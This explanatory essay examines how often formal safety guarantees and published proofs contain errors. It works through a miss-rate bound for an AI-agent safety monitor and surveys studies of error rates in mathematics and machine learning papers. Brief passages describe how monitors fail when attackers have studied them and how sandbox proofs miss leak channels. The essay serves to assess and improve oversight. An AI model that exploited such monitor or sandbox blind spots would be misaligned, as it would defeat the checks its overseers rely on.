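# How Often Formal Safety Guarantees in Machine Learning Papers Contain Errors

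## What a guarantee in a machine learning paper says, and how it can be wrong

A formal safety guarantee in machine learning is a mathematical statement that, under listed assumptions, a bad event cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. Researchers have offered guarantees that a training algorithm will settle on a good solution, that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its data, and that no small change to a photograph will flip the label a classifier gives it. They also offer guarantees for safety monitors, which score an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and raise an alarm or block the action when the score crosses a threshold.

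A guarantee is attractive because it covers cases that nobody tested. But it depends on a correct proof, often a long one in an appendix, and on the system that people actually run meeting the assumptions of that proof. Either condition can fail. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026), a paper about software that checks proofs in statistics, starts from the observation that few readers go through such proofs line by line. Counting the errors they miss requires first defining an error, and a small example shows that the word covers several different things.

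### A monitor with a perfect record

Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch dangerous actions by an AI agent and tests it on 300 dangerous cases. The monitor raises an alarm on all 300. The company wants to know the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor raises no alarm. The rate was zero on the test, but the true rate could be higher. A monitor that misses one dangerous case in a thousand would still catch all 300 about 74% of the time.

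What the engineers can do is rule out large miss rates. Write p for the true miss rate. If the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply:

probability of no miss in 300 cases = (1 − p)^300

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A monitor with a miss rate above 0.99% would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. So the company reports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most about 1%.

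The same reasoning applies outside AI. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit, 1 − α^(1/n), for a small drug trial in which none of n patients has the side effect of interest (α is the 5%). Drug-safety staff use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without harmful output are enough to bring the limit down to 1%, and that 2,995 are needed for 0.1%.

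Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) states the machine learning version as a theorem. For every distribution of cases, every classifier and every δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m test cases: if the classifier makes no errors on them, its true error rate p is at most ln(1/δ)/m. With 300 cases and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.999%. It is slightly looser than the exact 0.994% because Langford replaces (1 − p)^m with the larger e^(−pm).

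The theorem's *assumptions* are that the test cases come independently from one distribution, that the true error rate refers to that same distribution, and that whoever built the classifier committed to it before seeing the test cases. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the model. (Many guarantees for monitors need only exchangeability, the weaker condition that reordering old and new cases doesn't change their joint probability.) The *conclusion* is the inequality. The *failure probability*, δ, refers to the random draw of the test set. A company that repeated the test many times with fresh cases would get a misleading perfect record at most one time in twenty.

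The remaining part of the guarantee is its *quantifiers*, the phrases "for every distribution" and "for every classifier", whose order matters. For every monitor, the bound holds with probability 95%, but it does not follow that with probability 95% the bound holds for every monitor at once. Suppose the engineers try 100 versions of the monitor, each with a true miss rate of 1.5% and each on its own 300 cases. Any given version has about a 1% chance of having no misses, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has none is about 66%. If the engineers ship that version and quote the 1% bound, they have swapped the quantifiers, even though they haven't changed any formula.

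### Six faults

The plainest fault is a theorem that is *false as stated*, meaning that a counterexample meets every printed assumption but the conclusion fails. Langford describes a common practice that would produce one, which is to compute an interval for an error rate by taking the observed average and going two standard deviations either way. If a test finds no errors, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and the claim becomes "with 95% confidence, this monitor never misses". The monitor that misses one case in a thousand is a counterexample. Its test cases are independent and its builders followed the rules, but the claim is wrong in 74% of tests instead of the advertised 5%.

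A *proof gap* is a step whose justification fails, although the conclusion may still be true. Langford's shortcut depends on the inequality (1 − p)^m ≤ e^(−pm). If someone wrote it backwards, the proof would fail, but the bound would still be true. Langford motivates the inequality by plotting the two curves for m = 100. A strict referee could call that a gap too, because the plot covers only one value of m, but a line of calculus closes it.

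Sometimes a proof has a *missing assumption*, a condition that the paper leaves out and that would make the argument valid. If the monitor's theorem omits the word "independent", the proof still multiplies 300 probabilities, a step that requires independence. But people write test prompts from templates, and a monitor that catches one variant will tend to catch the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases count as about 88. Using 88 in place of 300 loosens the bound from 1% to roughly 3.3%, which Kaur treats as a first approximation. The omission can also make the theorem false. If the theorem covers any 300 cases, they could all be copies of one randomly chosen case, and a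 monitor that misses half of all cases would pass that test half the time.

A paper can also be entirely correct while its *assumptions do not hold where people use the system*. The engineers drew their 300 cases from last spring's attacks, but the deployed agent meets attackers who have since studied the monitor. In Kaur's extreme case, the harm lies in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches and the deployment distribution almost always does, so a perfect test record puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attack traffic may look more like the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public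 collection that could be used to check.

The same thing happens to non-statistical guarantees. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, discuss proofs that a program cannot escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it. Such a proof is about a model of the sandbox, so it can be valid even if the deployed sandbox leaks through a channel the model left out.

The *code* may also not do what the theorem describes. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm if a safety score falls below a threshold at any step of the output. If the code compares only the final score with the threshold, it implements a different monitor, which the theorem does not cover. The test script can also be wrong. If it silently skips the cases on which the monitor crashed, "300 out of 300" may really be 300 out of 310, and a monitor that raises no alarm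 when it crashes would then have an observed miss rate above 3%.

The last fault is that *readers take the theorem to guarantee more than it does*. The 1% bound covers only misses. A monitor that raises an alarm at every input misses nothing, but its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it raises an alarm, is 100%. Carter and Woolson warn against a similar mistake in medicine, in which a doctor sees no side effects in a handful of patients and infers that the treatment is harmless.

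The phrase "95% confidence" describes how often the procedure misleads, but people read it as the probability that this particular monitor is good. Suppose developers test 1,000 monitors, of which 100 never miss and 900 miss 1.2% of dangerous cases. All 100 good monitors get a perfect record, and so do about 24 of the others. Nearly one in five monitors with a perfect record therefore breaks the 1% bound, even though the theorem is correct and everybody applied it correctly.

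Experts make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. People often took a confidence interval to be the range where the true value probably lies. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* describes an experiment in which researchers and students accepted, on average, three of six false statements about confidence intervals, and experience with statistics made no visible difference. Critics replied that the statements had a defensible reading, so the exact score is debatable.

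Authors can also encourage readers to read too much into a guarantee. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain of "spurious theorems", which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. Such a theorem can be true and correctly proved. One example they give is a discussion in Steinhardt's own earlier work, which they say had limited relevance to the algorithm it accompanied.

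### Why the kind of fault matters

Some of these faults matter more than others to someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor. The backwards inequality is harmless, because the miss rate is still at most 1%. The template problem roughly triples the bound, which may or may not be tolerable. A mismatch between test and deployment can leave no bound at all, and rereading the proof won't reveal it. A theorem that is false only because a constant is slightly off may do less damage than a correct one applied in the wrong place, even though mathematicians would rank a false theorem as the worst of the six faults.

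Many published proofs are flawed but have true conclusions. She and Wang list three recent corrections to statistics papers. Two repair the proof of a theorem that still holds, and one corrects a false statement.

The usual safeguards cover only some of the ways a guarantee can be wrong. On one paper checklist, reproduced in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), authors state whether each theoretical result comes with its full assumptions and a "complete (and correct) proof". They are assessing their own proofs. An accurate yes would rule out false theorems, proof gaps and missing assumptions, but not errors in the code, in the deployment or in how readers understand the guarantee.

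Proof assistants, such as Lean, check the mathematics more strictly. They are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. Someone first translates the statement and its proof into the program's language, a step called formalization, and then a small trusted core, the kernel, checks each step. She and Wang demonstrate this with a lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x, whose proof relies on the claim that x and x − 1 always have the same sign. That claim cannot be proved, and the lemma is false at x = 1/2. For the monitor's bound, the kernel would reject the backwards inequality, and it would accept the product of 300 probabilities only if the author stated independence as a hypothesis or proved it from other hypotheses. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. A formal statement whose meaning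 differs from the original's is called a misformalization, and *AutoAssumption* (2026) acknowledges that a person has to check its own Lean proofs for this. The kernel also cannot check whether the 300 cases resemble real attacks.

How often guarantees are wrong depends on which faults one counts. She and Wang ran their software on a 2025 paper by Arab, Lando and Oliveira about heavy-tailed distributions, and it recorded a problem in eight of the twelve results it checked. Two of the eight were false as stated, four lacked an assumption, and two had a gap in the argument, including the main theorem, which is nevertheless true. One can therefore report the paper as two-thirds faulty, as one-sixth false, or as sound in its main result. None of these figures shows how common such faults are, because She and Wang chose the paper knowing that it already had a published correction. A stricter count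 would also include misprints. A definition in Langford's tutorial says "k or more" errors where the formula means "k or fewer", and anyone who followed the words would get an upper bound of 100% for every classifier, which is true but uninformative.

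## How often published proofs contain errors

An error rate has to come from papers that weren't chosen for their errors, which rules out She and Wang's example. Several researchers have measured error rates this way, with results ranging from well under 1% to 100%. Most of this variation comes from what they counted as an error and how thoroughly they checked.

### A reviewer who read the proofs

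For many years, almost the only figure available was that a third of published mathematics papers contain an error. It came from George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who reviewed articles for *Mathematical Reviews*. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) describes him as one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, read 51 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 17 reported an error. He counted an incorrect statement only if the author had believed it, which excluded misprints and easily corrected slips. Eight of the 17 reviews reported an incorrect result, and the other nine reported an error only in a proof. Two of the eight papers with incorrect results had false theorems because they relied on two other papers in which Bergman had also found mistakes.

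Across all 84 of Bergman's reviews, the proportions are similar: 28 papers had an error (33%) and 11 had an incorrect result (13%). The two figures are easy to confuse. In talks over about ten years, Lamport told audiences that a third of papers contained incorrect theorems, which overstated the share of papers with false results by a factor of two and a half. Lamport (2019) apologized for this in *Errors in Proofs* and said that it should have been "incorrect proofs or theorems".

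The sample has several weaknesses, most of which Lamport points out himself. All the papers come from Bergman's own area of algebra. One person sorted the reviews, and the sorting depends on a guess about what each author believed. Lamport is somewhat reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and got the same total. But on the second pass he couldn't decide about one review and put it in whichever group reproduced the old number, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample, they would only narrow the share with an error to between 24% and 44%, and the share with an incorrect result to between 7% and 22%.

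Other evidence from human readers is anecdotal. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. It also mentions another mathematician, who guessed nearer 1% of papers, and retells Gian-Carlo Rota's story about the collected works of David Hilbert. The publishers found the original papers full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. These stories agree with Lamport's data that proofs are wrong more often than theorems are.

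### Checking 2,500 machine learning papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) randomly sampled 2,500 peer-reviewed machine learning papers, the oldest from 2018. Of these, 1,600 came from ICLR and 500 from NeurIPS, two of the field's main conferences, and 400 came from the journal TMLR.

The checker consisted mainly of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in two roles. One copy read the paper and listed objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid derivation or a number in the text that contradicts a table. A second copy reviewed the list, removed those it judged to be false alarms, and marked the potentially substantive mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues told both copies to ignore novelty, writing quality and experimental design.

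The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The second figure is a weak measure of reliability, because a reference to the wrong equation number is enough for a paper to be counted. A stricter and more useful category is the potentially substantive mistake, which Bianchi and colleagues define as one that could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that a typical reader wouldn't easily clear up. The checker flagged at least one of these in 27% of the whole sample. The share was highest for TMLR, at 36.0%, followed by NeurIPS at 30.8% and ICLR at 23.8%.

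Even this category includes errors that don't make a theorem wrong. One 2018 ICLR paper describes a dataset of 30 million pairs that actually contains about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the human reviewer called this error substantive because it could mislead readers, but no proof depends on the figure.

Another example is much closer to a failed guarantee. A 2021 ICLR paper states a theorem about neural networks that turn a graph (a set of nodes joined by arrows) into a numerical summary. According to the theorem, different graphs always get different summaries, provided that three component functions never give the same output for different inputs. The proof takes two graphs with the same summary and infers that they have the same end nodes with the same values. This step is at least a gap in the proof, because the last component function pools the node values as an unordered collection.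 Equal summaries therefore show that the two collections match, but not which node each value came from.

Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of the problems the checker flagged, or about 2.5 per paper. Problems in tables and figures accounted for only 9%, although a checker given only the paper cannot check whether the reported statistics follow from the data.

The number of flagged mistakes per paper has also risen. The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. ICLR papers went from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and TMLR papers from 5.0 to 5.5 over a shorter period. Part of the increase could come from longer files, because NeurIPS only began to require appendices in the main file in 2024–2025. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS check on the first ten pages of each paper and still found a rise, both in mistakes per paper and in the share of papers with a substantive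 mistake. They suggest haste as a cause, since submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

A checker can raise false alarms or miss errors. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors, and its *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags.

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake and reviewed all 316 flags in them by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five of their own published papers, planted six errors in every copy, and ran the checker on all 15 copies three times. On average, it found 60% of the 90 planted errors and 67% of the mathematical ones.

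These figures allow a rough correction of the 30.8% for NeurIPS. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker had marked 76 as substantive and the human readers marked 86, but only 62 were in both groups.

share of substantive flags that are right ≈ 0.832 × 62/76 ≈ 0.68

papers with a correct substantive flag ≈ 30.8% × 0.68 ≈ 21%

share of substantive mistakes that the checker flags as substantive ≈ 0.60 × 62/86 ≈ 0.43

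papers with a substantive mistake ≈ 21% / 0.43 ≈ 48%

Each line of the calculation adds an assumption. The calculation assumes that false alarms are equally common among substantive flags and other flags, and that every flagged paper has exactly one substantive flag. It also assumes that the checker finds real substantive mistakes as often as planted mistakes of all kinds, and that every faulty paper contains exactly one substantive mistake.

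Assuming one flag or one mistake per paper is too simple, because the 60 papers contained at least 76 substantive flags. A paper with several flags is more likely to have at least one that is right, so the 21% is too low. The checker is less likely to miss every mistake in a paper that has several, so the 48% is probably too high. The true share for NeurIPS is then somewhere between a fifth and a half. False alarms raise the raw 30.8% and missed errors lower it, so it may not be far off.

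The assumption about planted errors is harder to judge. Some of the planted errors were simple miscalculations or wrong citations, which are easier to catch than a subtle flaw in a long proof. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested somewhat older models on real errors. It used 245 papers withdrawn from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The authors had stated what was wrong with each paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, could name up to five problems per paper and found the stated error in about half of the papers. The study used two other AI runs to decide whether a named problem matched the stated error, so that figure is approximate too. If GPT-5 also finds only half of the real errors, the upper estimate rises from 48% to 58%.

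### Searching for counterexamples

The mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues call substantive include false theorems, broken proofs of true theorems, and wrong dataset sizes. Searching for counterexamples picks out only the theorems that are false as stated.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a search for false theorems in arXiv papers. He and four colleagues ran it for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They had GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, extract the papers' main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, they sorted the counterexamples by severity.

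| Outcome | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

If the counterexamples are right, 64% of the earlier papers contain at least one theorem that is false as stated. Most of these failures are harmless. For instance, a theorem about every whole number might fail at zero, where nobody would use it. About one in seventeen of the earlier papers contains a major error, meaning one that would worry someone who relied on the theorem.

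The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of 656 papers and 2 of 137, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 8.0% and 0.4% to 5.2%. The intervals overlap, and two papers are weak evidence of a trend. Still, if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The drop in counterexamples of all grades, from 64% of papers to 39%, is far too large to be due to chance.

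Gehrunger thinks some authors probably ran an AI check before posting and fixed the errors it found. Gehrunger also suggests that part of the effect may be because more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated (over a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use in that period), and a model may have a harder time finding errors in an AI-generated argument. Recent theorems are more reliable if authors fixed their errors, but not if the model is just missing them. People or a proof assistant could distinguish the two explanations by checking some of the later papers in which the model found no errors.

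The search also misses flawed proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. In Lamport's data, 17 of the 28 faulty papers had no incorrect result, so a search like Gehrunger's would miss all of them. The 5.95% is therefore most fairly compared with the 13% of Lamport's papers that had an incorrect result. The 13% is higher, but with only 84 papers, the uncertainty is wide enough for the two rates to be roughly compatible.

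Gehrunger's post does not mention a human check of the counterexamples, but a much smaller test included one. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check "a few dozen" published papers in areas of personal interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. Some of these findings were real counterexamples to stated theorems. Five papers out of a few dozen suggests an error rate of very roughly one in ten, but Castillo-Ramirez notes that nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the rest.

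Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports a far larger automated count, also of mathematics papers on arXiv. The system generates its own proof, compares it with the paper's, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct". The error rates range from 3.6% in geometric topology (16 of 446 papers) to 13.6% in history and overview (55 of 403), with 11.4% in dynamical systems (2,347 of 20,666).

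Those rates look plausible beside the others, but they deserve much less weight. Rivin does not report how many of the flags a person confirmed. Of the seven faulty papers by Leonhard Euler that Rivin highlights, four are labeled as cases where both the paper and the model were wrong, and a fifth was merely incomplete. The total number of papers is 37,000 in the abstract, 65,000 in the conclusion, and 48,996 when the rows in the table of error rates are added up. Category theory has an error rate of 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. A second table sorts 13,198 geometric topology papers by quality, although the error count for that field covers only 446. These problems make it hard to know what the rates measure, though they don't prove that the rates are wrong.

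### Running the paper as a program

Another way to test a paper is to turn its definitions into a program and run it. In *Run Your Research*, Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012) did this with nine papers from a 2009 conference on functional programming. Papers in that area often define a small programming language through a list of rules and then make claims about every possible program in that language. The team entered the rules in Redex, a tool that makes such definitions executable, and turned the papers' claims into conjectures that the software could test. They found mistakes in all nine papers.

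Redex tests a claim by generating random programs and looking for one that violates it. In a demonstration, Klein and colleagues test whether every expression in a small language is either a finished value or can be reduced one step further. After nine attempts, Redex finds a counterexample consisting of a single undefined variable, which is not a value and cannot be reduced.

They also re-examined a 2007 paper whose figures came directly from a Redex model that its authors had already tested thoroughly. Random tests found three previously unknown errors. One was visible in the published figures, where the rules left out two places where the language should evaluate an expression. A program with the sum 1 + 2 in such a place would get stuck instead of computing 3.

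Nine out of nine is the highest rate in any of these studies, partly because Klein and colleagues define mistakes broadly. They count misprints, since a reader who is still trying to understand a model can't easily tell a misprint from an unfamiliar rule. Execution exposed at least one mistake in every paper, which is a much weaker finding than nine false theorems. One of the nine had mistakes even though somebody had already verified its essential result in Coq, a proof assistant. Machine checks of pure mathematics also turn up omissions, as in a formalization of *Annals of Mathematics* papers in which 7 of 50 lacked an assumption.

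### Proofs written by AI

All the older counts cover proofs by people. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. All three failed because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

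*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 14 further proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, and describes such repairs as normal for mathematics at the research frontier. That brings the total to 17 known faults, or 2.4% of the manuscripts, after four days of public scrutiny.

This figure is a lower bound from a very short period, and only some of the manuscripts have formal proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which rules out a faulty step in the formal proof. At that date, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, readers depend on the written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

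Like the two papers in Lamport's sample, the three withdrawals show how errors spread. Leech and colleagues describe a proof in the release that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If either result were wrong, the proof would fail, even if every step in its own manuscript were correct.

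### Errors that leave no public trace

Counting corrections and withdrawals gives too low a number, though it is much easier than rereading papers. One reason is that an author who can fix a proof usually just posts a new version. In OpenAI's release, the company withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14, so a tally of withdrawals would have included fewer than a fifth of the known faults.

The same problem affects arXiv as a whole. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers that authors withdrew from the archive up to September 2024, along with the comments they left. Zhang and Abernethy report that 6,018 of these are classed as having critical errors. Many of the others were withdrawn for different reasons. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, about 3,100 were incomplete and 2,800 contained material that later went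 into larger studies.

Besrour and Färber report over 2.28 million arXiv submissions by December 2024, so authors withdrew roughly 0.26% of papers over a critical error. That is less than a twentieth of the rate of major errors in Gehrunger's earlier group. The comparison is a little unfair, since his search covered mathematics and arXiv includes other fields. Mathematics accounts for about half of the withdrawals in the set that Zhang and Abernethy cleaned by hand, so its withdrawal rate is probably higher than 0.26%. But it would reach 6% only if arXiv held about 50,000 mathematics papers, and Rivin's table contains nearly that many from five categories.

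Most withdrawal comments also don't make clear what kind of error was found. Zhang and Abernethy used an AI model to find comments that clearly specified the error, and only 2,190 of the 6,018 did. Others were as vague as "some mistakes". Several authors left the same sentence about a crucial sign error in equation 1. Zhang and Abernethy suspect that arXiv once provided this sentence as a template.

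Most withdrawn preprints never went through peer review, so published papers might contain fewer errors. Pesquisa FAPESP quotes Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions at the University of Zagreb, as saying that peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors. Bianchi and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that, since all 2,500 papers they studied had passed review.

After publication, authors have little reason to correct the record. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many known mistakes survive only as folklore among specialists. For example, one of the five confirmed errors is in Theorem 17 of a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, who had noticed it months before the AI flagged it. The theorem still seems to hold with a corrected argument, but a count of published corrections in those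 months would have missed the error. Lamport looked for earlier data on errors in mathematics and found only a 2013 article by Joseph Grcar about how often journals publish errata. Grcar also states that authors report few errors that way.

Corrections can come decades after publication. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists published proofs that later failed. Daniel Biss retracted a 2002 paper in 2017. A counterexample to a 1961 theorem by Jan-Erik Roos, which many mathematicians knew and used, appeared in 2002. In 2018, Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that a claim from 1970 was false and listed other papers that the flaw affected. Any count of known errors in recent papers, which matter most in machine learning, will therefore miss errors not yet found.

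Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where retraction can be even rarer. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions at ten large publishers, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences. ACM has retracted 354 works, or 5.65 per 10,000 publications, a middling rate. But 98.3% of those retractions relate to a single incident. The remaining six or so, in a catalogue that goes back to 1997, amount to about one per 100,000 publications.

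ACM made its first retraction in 2020 and describes its threshold for retracting as "extremely high". It has no recorded retractions for seven of the ten most common reasons elsewhere, including concerns about data. It also keeps some removed works in a non-public archive, so outsiders can't count them. NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR distribute their papers through a different platform, OpenReview, so ACM's record is at most weak evidence about those venues. But with a threshold like ACM's, a paper with a broken proof could easily stay in the proceedings unmarked, so a low retraction rate would not be evidence that the published theorems are true.

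### Which count comes closest to safety guarantees

| Source | Papers | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 mathematics papers that Bergman reviewed | Incorrect statement that the author believed | 33%; incorrect result in 13% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 machine learning papers | Potentially substantive mistake, flagged by GPT-5 | ICLR 23.8%, NeurIPS 30.8%, TMLR 36.0% |
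| Proofs and Prompts | 656 arXiv papers, then 137 later ones | Counterexample that forces authors to rework a central claim | 5.95% (4.4–8.0%), then 1.46% (0.4–5.2%) |
| Castillo-Ramirez | "A few dozen" mathematics papers | Mistake flagged by AI and confirmed by hand | 5 papers |
| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv mathematics papers | Automated verdict | 3.6–13.6%, depending on field |
| Klein and colleagues | 9 programming-language papers | Any mistake found by running the definitions | 9 of 9 |
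| Leech and colleagues | 722 AI-written manuscripts | Withdrawal or repair within four days | 3 withdrawn, 14 repaired |
| Zhang and Abernethy | About 2.28 million arXiv papers | Authors withdrew the paper over a critical error | 0.26% |

None of these counts is specific to safety guarantees. The closest substitute is the one by Bianchi and colleagues. It used a random sample of papers from venues where machine learning researchers publish many of their guarantees, and its checker's error rate has been measured. It is still a loose fit, because the sample includes many papers with no theorems and so no proofs to get wrong. A paper with a guarantee and a forty-page appendix has more room for mathematical mistakes than the average paper in the sample, so its chance of containing a substantive mistake could well be above 30.8%.

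Gehrunger's search is a better guide to the narrower question of how often the main theorem is false. It suggests a single-digit percentage for papers from before August 2026. But the search was for counterexamples to mathematical theorems, and Gehrunger's post gives no breakdown by subject, so it's unclear how well the figure applies to statistical bounds in machine learning.

Cryptography may be the closest match, because its researchers also prove that a system will hold up against an attacker. Bernstein's list includes several such proofs that failed. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for an encryption method called OCB2, which later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the method. In 2024 two teams found a similar flaw in a 2007 proof for XCB, a method meant for uses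 such as disk encryption. These cases show that a false security guarantee can last more than a decade, even in a field where many people try to break such guarantees. They don't provide an error rate, because Bernstein lists only the proofs that failed.

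## How often reported statistics contain errors

The 1% bound in the monitor example needs only a few lines of algebra. Most of the possible errors are in how the engineers picked the cases, how they counted the misses, and whether the printed bound follows from the counts. Many safety claims depend on such measurements, so errors in published statistics matter as much as errors in proofs. The largest body of evidence on statistical errors comes from psychology, whose journals print test results in a fixed format that a program can read.

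### Recomputing p-values

A psychologist who compares two groups usually reports three numbers. The test statistic measures the difference relative to the noise in the data, and the degrees of freedom roughly reflect how much data there is. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant". The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it to check the reported value.

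Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked reported p-values with a program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, searches for strings such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", and recomputes the p-value from the 2.0 and the 28. Here it gets 0.055, which looks like an error. But the 2.0 may have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which would give p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613. Because part of that range is below 0.05, statcheck accepts the result. If rounding can't explain a mismatch, statcheck records an *inconsistency*. The inconsistency is *gross* if the reported and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

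The team ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. The rates per p-value were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%. Articles with many results have more chances to contain an error. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) but one of the lowest rates per p-value.

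A gross inconsistency may come from a typo, such as a misplaced decimal point in the test statistic beside a correct p-value, so it doesn't necessarily mean the finding is false. However, gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Recomputing all the p-values lowers the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%. The inconsistencies did not become more common over time, unlike the mistakes that the GPT-5 audit found in machine learning papers.

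### The dispute over false alarms

Some of statcheck's flags are wrong. Schmidt (2016) found this when the program flagged two of his own papers, and he describes the problem in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often raise their p-values to compensate. For some of these corrections, they customarily report the original test statistic and degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value, which statcheck flags as a mismatch. If they forget to make the correction, the numbers match and statcheck does not flag the paper.

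In the first paper, 14 of 18 flags were false alarms, and in the second, 16 of 17 were. Nuijten and colleagues had argued that corrections were too rare to matter, because only 0.03% of their articles mentioned the Huynh-Feldt correction, which Schmidt used. Schmidt replied that two of the 49 articles in their own validation sample used it. If only 0.03% of articles used the correction, about one in 10,000 samples of that size would contain two or more of them.

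In the same validation sample, human coders found 4.3% of p-values inconsistent, while statcheck reported 7.2%. Part of the difference came from 11 corrected p-values and from 11 others printed as ".000", which statcheck counts as an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. The two methods nearly agreed on gross inconsistencies, which matter more, at 0.9% and 1.0%.

Estimates of statcheck's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, vary a lot. Schmidt reanalyzed newer validation data from Nuijten's team and calculated that 60% of the flags were correct and that the program caught 52% of the real inconsistencies. Applying the 60% to the original data would lower the 9.7% to about 6%. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) found 29 correct flags, five false ones and no misses among 252 complete test results, a precision of 85%.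 Schmidt also cites a reanalysis by Daniël Lakens, in which only about a third of the inconsistent p-values were higher than the values statcheck calculated. Statistical corrections raise p-values, so they can explain at most that third.

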